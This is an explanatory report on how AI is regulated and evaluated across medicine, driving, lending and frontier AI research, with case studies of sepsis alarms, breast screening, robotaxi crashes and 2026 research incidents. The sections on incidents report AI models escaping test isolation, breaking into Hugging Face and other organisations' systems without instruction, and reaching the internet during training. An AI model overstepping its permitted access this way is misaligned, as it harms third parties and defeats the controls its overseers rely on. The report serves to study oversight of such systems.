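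Under a stricter test in Regulation B, a lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then it may not count old age against an applicant. The system's developers must have used accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. A lender that buys the system and cannot check it against its own customers during development must do so once it has enough experience with them. SR 26-2 leaves it to the bank to judge whether it needs such local evidence.

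If a general-purpose model replaced the retinal screener, it would need its own authorisation, and the FDA would have to decide whether the new technology raised different questions of safety from its predicate. The UN driving rules are technology-neutral, so a robotaxi that runs on a general-purpose model faces the same standard as any other, although its maker may find the safety case harder to write. If a bank replaced its scoring model with a generative one, the new model would fall outside the scope of SR 26-2, but the bank would still have to explain refusals.

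These texts are good evidence of what regulators demand, but much weaker evidence of whether the systems work. A 510(k) clearance establishes that the FDA found a device equivalent to another one. It does not show that patients keep more of their sight. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the new driving rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept in SR 26-2 that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

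## How oversight of research systems differs

Most rules in medicine, transport and finance apply to finished products, or at least to models with a stated purpose. Oversight of research depends more on whether the researchers already know what the system is for. A team testing a new retinal screener knows the task and can use safeguards that clinical researchers have developed over decades. A company training a general-purpose model has no fixed use in mind and finds out what the model can do by testing it.

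### Research on systems with a known task

Before a clinical study enrols anyone, an ethics committee considers whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. In the United States, the FDA must also approve the study if the device poses a significant risk. Researchers can make a diagnostic study much safer by running the software in the background. Doctors examine and treat each patient as usual, so a wrong result harms nobody, and the researchers later compare the software's results with the doctors' findings.

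Self-driving cars tested on public roads share them with real traffic, so these tests rely on permits and safety drivers. California requires companies to train their test drivers, carry $5 million of insurance or the equivalent, and report collisions. A safety driver protects people only while paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

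A trading firm can do most of its research on past market data. It might fit a strategy to prices from 2015 to 2020, then test it on prices from 2021 to 2023. The main danger at this stage is mistaking luck for a strategy that works. If the firm tries 100 worthless strategies on a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about five will pass. A cautious firm therefore starts real trading with small sums.

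Because the task is known, reviewers in all these fields know what a mistake would look like and whom it would harm. An ethics committee can ask how many cases of retinopathy the software might miss, and what would happen to those patients. The committee could not ask such precise questions about a model that might do anything from translating poetry to finding flaws in code.

### How general-purpose models differ

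Wang and colleagues identify four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI that matter for regulation. The first is that generality makes a model a poor target for rules. Systems that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar concerns about unfairness and unexplained decisions, so one law can sensibly cover them all. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. The uses do share the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, so rules for models tend to rely on these. Such properties are easy to measure but are poor indicators of any particular harm.

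The second difference is that general-purpose models are harder to evaluate. The third is that they raise legal problems that were minor or absent before, including copyright in a model's output, defamation, voice-cloning fraud and help with weapons. Each has its own body of law and experts. Some of these problems begin during research, because a company copies books into its training data long before it releases anything.

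Fourth, responsibility is spread across more companies. One company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third build it into an app. Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier substantially helped integrate it into the product. Fine-tuning alters the component, so a court may struggle to separate one company's work from another's. This is less of a problem before release, when one company usually controls the model and the computers it runs on, but it can still arise if that company hires an outside firm to build its tests, as Anthropic found in 2026.

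### Why their tests settle less

Wang and colleagues argue that a test of a task-specific system can be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. Suppose a laboratory tests a retinal screener on 2,000 photographs not used in training, 400 of which show disease. The test is targeted because the software's only task is to match the ophthalmologists' grades. It is well scoped because the developers can state in advance which patients and cameras the software is for, and collect photographs that represent them. It is reproducible because a second laboratory with the same software and photographs will get the same figures. If the software flags 360 of the 400 photographs that show disease, both laboratories will calculate a sensitivity of 90%. Such tests can still mislead, for example if all the photographs come from one hospital, but a reviewer knows to look for that.

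A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so evaluators choose broad abilities, such as reasoning, and often measure them with exam-style questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between these scores and performance in real work "often quite tenuous". A model that passes a medical exam may still be unable to get a clear history from a frightened patient. Evaluators also cannot test every kind of request, because users can type anything. Results change with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and any fine-tuning, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

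Even when one team repeats the same test, a model's behaviour can vary between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave to the company's Claude Mythos 5 model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had a 9 in 43 chance of such actions, testers who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none.

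Failing to find an ability in a model is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, because better prompts or tools might have brought it out. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI established this ability only after it had a model to test, whereas the developer of a retinal screener chooses an ability first and then trains for it.

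### The research exclusions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research, one based on purpose and the other on timing. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An astronomy department whose network only sorts images of galaxies can rely on this exclusion for as long as it uses the network. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so a company developing a credit score can rely on that exclusion until it sells or starts using the score.

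Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so if the company tries its score on actual loan applicants, it loses the exclusion for that test. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, the company needs a test plan, approval from the national authority and, generally, the participants' informed consent. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Meeting these conditions requires that someone can describe the test in advance.

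The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and a company could keep a model to itself permanently. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, analyses the arguments for and against the Act covering such models.

The main argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use rests on its definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that gives an AI system to its own staff in Dublin has put it into service. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there.

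However, the clause listing who must comply mentions putting *systems* into service, but mentions only placing general-purpose *models* on the market. The Act's preamble also suggests that model duties should not apply to purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could also claim the scientific research exclusion.

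Pistillo proposes reading the provisions as successive stages. Under this reading, the Act does not cover work before internal deployment, but it covers a system once it is deployed internally, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. A model that helps scientists but also reviews the company's contracts would be covered. However, a company might argue that using a model only to design its successor counts as scientific research. Many safety researchers worry most about this use, because it could speed up AI development beyond what people can check.

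Companies that market the most powerful general-purpose models must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This gives regulators more power over a model headed for market than over a research model that its maker never intends to sell.

### Internal use under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

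The duty is clearer than anything in the European text, but it leaves much to the company, which writes its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both SB 53 and the AI Act, covers models the company has deployed externally, but internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most categories of incident require actual injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might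 not fit any category.

### Incidents during research in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models got past controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

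OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. TechSpot identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system. A fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

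Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Because a search can miss cases, the number of incidents any laboratory discloses is best read as a minimum. Most accounts of these incidents also come from the companies themselves, although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published separate reports on OpenAI's July incident.

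The AISI test was different because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was their normal practice at the time. They have since stopped. In both this test and Anthropic's own, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products. Such a test can therefore be riskier than ordinary use of the same model, whether or not it is already on sale.

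OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from working in research runs where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also extended its monitoring to more training and testing. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were now expected to pause the activity.

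On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet while training on an ordinary search task and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to resume training the model involved.

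In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Because the safety case stated this assumption, OpenAI could identify what it had got wrong. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. A robotaxi maker can list the roads and weather its safety case must cover, whereas an AI laboratory has to account for abilities it may not have discovered.

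The same day, OpenAI delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It gives three reasons for strict controls at this stage: research models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do (OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem), and models in training take huge numbers of actions that no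 person checks one by one.

Moving a model to internal use brings a different risk, because the model can then reach the company's messages and source code, and the internet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. But OpenAI's leaders and board committee still oversee the reviews, and no public authority has to approve a model's move from one stage to the next, whereas the FDA must approve a new medical device.

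### Whether rules on uses could cover these incidents

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally target the uses and effects of AI rather than its technical features. They warn that developers can avoid rules based on technology. EU law on genetically modified crops, for example, focused on recombinant DNA methods. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which the rules treated differently even though the risks may be as great.

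The July incident is a problem for this approach because the research model had no customers, intended use or planned release. An agency responsible for AI in hiring, lending or medicine would therefore have had no reason to inspect it. The AI Act's limit on real-world testing would not have helped much either, because OpenAI had planned a laboratory test and the models' own actions took it outside the laboratory.

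Rules on effects work somewhat better, because breaking into another company's computers is illegal in many countries, whatever tool someone uses. However, American and British computer crime laws generally require a person to have acted intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have a civil claim for negligence, but a court would hear it only after the damage was done.

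A regulator could also count the test itself as the use it regulates. Governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and they could license companies to run AI agents in hacking tests. But the licence would still need to take into account the model's ability to hack, because the same test is harmless with a model that cannot.

Wang and colleagues allow rules based on a model's technical features as a last resort, when rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The July incident clearly meets the first condition. It partly meets the second, since the danger is real and comes from the model's abilities, although the known damage was far from catastrophic. Whether the third is met depends on the rule. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much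 computing power as the activity it monitored, and the monitoring also caused delays. That is expensive, but a company that can afford frontier training can probably afford it.

The regulator would still have to decide which models to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies models by their tested abilities. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the requirement had not yet applied to the model responsible.

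Another problem is that a company may have to run a dangerous test to learn whether a model needs safeguards. A rule could avoid this by requiring strong isolation for every hacking test of a frontier model, before anyone knows the result. This rule would depend on both the activity and the model, and would fit the 2026 incidents better than a rule based on either alone.

### The burden on ordinary science

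Many scientists have the opposite concern, that rules aimed at a few large companies will hinder ordinary research. In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor later vetoed, would damage academic and open-source work by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Wang and colleagues criticise the bill because it would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm before they knew how anyone would use it.

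Compute thresholds can also cover research they weren't meant to regulate. Wang and colleagues give the example of climate modelling, which can require as much computing as a powerful language model without posing similar dangers. SB 53 reduces the burden on universities by applying its strictest requirements only to companies with large revenues.

The AI Act's exclusions for research are limited. If a university hospital builds a retinal screener for a study and later uses it in routine care, scientific research is no longer the screener's sole purpose, as the exclusion requires. Scientists who work with a company may not know at the start whether their model will become a product. They can rely on Article 2(8) in the meantime, but only until they test the model in real conditions, which is often the most useful part of medical research.

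This complaint is mostly a prediction so far, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. It is strongest against rules that ignore a project's size and danger, and weak against isolating hacking tests of frontier models, which few university groups could afford to run anyway.

### Biological design models

A narrow AI system can be dangerous. Biological design models, for example, learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, which can help researchers develop medicines, enzymes and vaccines. If such a model could also help somebody design a more harmful virus, it would be dangerous even though it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

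In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models from the Evo family, trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people and might one day help treat infections. The experiment shows that a model confined to biology can produce a working virus genome, but not that a model could design a human pathogen, which would be a much harder task. For a later model, Evo 2, the developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution.

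In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company examined how someone might misuse their model. The company reported that the model generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making them would have required materials and skills that the model did not supply.

Evo 2 is also an example of a specialised model that rules for general-purpose AI can fail to cover. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 20 times the European Commission's compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but Evo 2 does not meet the Commission's full criterion because it generates DNA rather than language or pictures. It is also far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

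A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Wang and colleagues treat catastrophic risk as one feature that distinguishes general-purpose AI from task-specific AI. Biological design models weaken that distinction. Many of them, like RETFound, learn by self-supervision from data in a single field. Safety depends on a model's particular abilities, which its breadth does not reliably predict.

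Wang and colleagues' practical advice on biosecurity works for both domain-specific and general-purpose models. They trace a possible harm from intention to physical result and look for steps where authorities can intervene. Even a good digital design is harmless until somebody turns it into biological material, so governments can screen orders for such materials, license researchers who work with dangerous agents and enforce laboratory security. These controls work the same way whether the design came from a language model, a DNA model or a person. Wang and colleagues expect the physical barriers to remain largely in place, but they advise regulators to check whether AI is weakening any barrier that existing rules depend on, especially people's lack of expertise.

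### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would regulate AI by what it is or could become. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the ban would apply before anyone built a superintelligence. Its definition includes systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify.

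Such a ban would close the gap that the July incident exposed, because it would apply to a model in a laboratory even if nobody had chosen a use for it. The clause on modification makes the ban harder to avoid, because without that clause a company could switch off one ability, declare the system legal and switch the ability back on later.

It is hard to decide which modifications count as easy. Writing a new instruction takes seconds, and connecting a model to a search tool may take an afternoon. Fine-tuning takes more data and skill, but much less than training a model from scratch. If fine-tuning counts as easy, the definition could include models that lack the banned traits at release. What counts as easy might also change as AI systems get better at modifying other AI systems.

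Under the clause, the ban would not cover a retinal screener trained only on photographs of eyes, because the screener could not easily become a superintelligence. The ban might cover a medical chatbot that runs on a powerful general-purpose model, because the bill would take into account what the model could do if someone removed its restriction to health questions.

The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Supporters of keeping AI narrow might accept that result for the most capable systems, though it would also set back researchers who use the same models for harmless work. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would focus on an activity inside the laboratory, where the AI Act's treatment of internal use is also most uncertain.

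## What trials, accident reports and safety records show about deployed systems

A regulator's approval, a robotaxi company's safety case and a bank's validation are predictions about how a system will behave in use. Clinical trials, accident investigations and crash statistics let outsiders check those predictions. In the best-documented failures, people found the problem after release, through independent studies, police citations, company monitoring or heavy losses. This is partly a selection effect, because faults that reviewers catch before release rarely leave a public record.

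### The Epic sepsis alarm

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic health records to American hospitals, built a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, though the FDA had not reviewed it.

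In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's model, meaning a test on patients whose data had not been used to build it. They compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at their institution, using a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
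| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients with sepsis it flagged were already receiving treatment. It flagged only 183 whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alerts.

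Some of the false alarms were due to the rarity of sepsis rather than the model. In the same hospital, a much better model that caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged only 10% of patients without sepsis would produce 2,042 true alerts and 3,590 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alerts would still be false.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it doesn't affect the model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Other external tests found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation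 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The first version used the same fixed weights in every hospital, although hospitals differ in their patients and in how staff record care. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis under a widely accepted clinical definition.

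The second version is better at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four large American health systems. But most alerts were still false, and results varied considerably between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model itself and find ways to silence repeated alerts. Validation is more necessary because the model is trained on local data, so a new hospital would be using a version that the study had not tested.

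External validation revealed a problem that Epic had missed in its own tests and that many hospitals never looked for. But this kind of validation measures only whether alerts are accurate. To learn whether the alerts save lives, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without them.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the program sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, two read those at high risk, and all of them could see the program's marks. Because assignment was random, a sizeable difference in results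 between the groups would probably be due to the new procedure.

The researchers planned three analyses of the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first, which covered 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage the researchers could say only that detection had not declined. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the second analysis, which covered the whole trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

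Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The third analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Finding only more harmless cancers would not change this number. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI.

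That reduction was small enough to be chance, with 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual kind, and it did. The data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%, within the 20% limit they had set beforehand. The trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better on this measure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more favourable, citing a significant rise in sensitivity of 6.7 percentage points and the fact that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

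MASAI is much stronger evidence than a comparison with stored scans, but it covers only one procedure in one Swedish region. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which the maker has since updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the two versions' figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. On that evidence, the update mainly improved recognition of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

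### The Uber death in Tempe

An accident investigation starts from a single failure and works backwards. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct its decisions. It published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

KJZZ (2018), a local radio station, reported preliminary findings that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The car was travelling at roughly 43 mph, so she was more than 100 metres away, and a car braking hard can stop from that speed in about 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to infer that she was crossing the road.

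The design of Uber's self-driving system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," according to the NTSB report quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its system was driving.

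That left the safety driver to prevent the crash, but the system was not designed to warn her. She looked up from her phone about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB also called for a federal review before companies test such cars on public roads. The NTSB has no power to order this change.

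The investigation shows in detail how several weaknesses combined in one crash, but it can't establish how often Uber's cars nearly hit other people or whether they were more dangerous per mile than human drivers.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response because it takes a damaged vehicle out of traffic.

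Cruise staff described the first part of the collision to regulators but not the dragging. They played a video of the whole event in meetings, over a poor internet connection, and later said they had expected the video to be clear without explanation. California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen the dragging, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty.

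The incident shows how much oversight after release depends on what companies report. An engineer who read only the first account would have concluded that the car had braked for a pedestrian it could hardly have avoided. They would not have suspected a fault in the pull-over manoeuvre, which every car in the fleet could repeat. By contrast, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day. The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

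### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes the largest safety record of any robotaxi service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
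|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

This works out to about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes regardless of fault.

The result depends on how Waymo built the benchmark. Its researchers used police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

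They also count the vehicles involved in human crashes rather than the crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Robotaxi operators count each of their vehicles that crashes, so comparing that count with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own analysis of 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. To decide which crashes to count, the researchers reviewed 736 that robotaxi companies had reported on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged only 22% serious enough for a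 reasonable person to report.

Their results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If the police in one city record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are. Insurance claims avoid this problem. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models.

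Streetsblog USA also objects that average human driving is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whereas the new UN rules set the standard at the safety of a competent and careful driver. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but it has no crash rate for such drivers on real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. The published comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm on city streets than the traffic they replace, but it doesn't show whether they meet the UN standard.

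It also does not apply to other companies. IIHS identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate, because Cruise had not published its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *m* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*). To rule out the rate *r* with 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less:

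e^(−*rm*) ≤ 0.05, so *rm* ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, and *m* ≥ 3/*r*.

In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Under the statistical rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

| Death rate to rule out, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
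|---|---|
| 1.2 (roughly the US average) | 250 million |
| 0.6 (half the average) | 500 million |
| 0.12 (a tenth of the average) | 2.5 billion |

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count that ignores fault includes the crash. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 395 million miles.

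Smaller improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the national average, the difference would become statistically significant only after about 4.5 billion miles. Over that distance, one would expect 54 deaths at the average rate and about 43 at the fleet's rate. The national rate is also a rough standard for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads.

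The calculation assumes the system stays the same throughout. Waymo updates its software regularly and pools the miles from all versions, so a dangerous new release could be on the road for weeks before it noticeably changed the total.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

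NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what followed. The company's monitoring recorded the first case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo finished updating its 3,067 cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then the police had issued 12 citations. Nobody was hit, so the fault does not appear in the crash statistics. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, according to the NTSB, which also looked into the incidents.

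On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, the company narrowed its cars' operational design domain by keeping them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This did not make the cars any better at handling water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls the restriction an interim remedy and says a permanent one is still in development.

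Waymo's cars have had more trouble with freeway construction zones. Six drove past closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. The company took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

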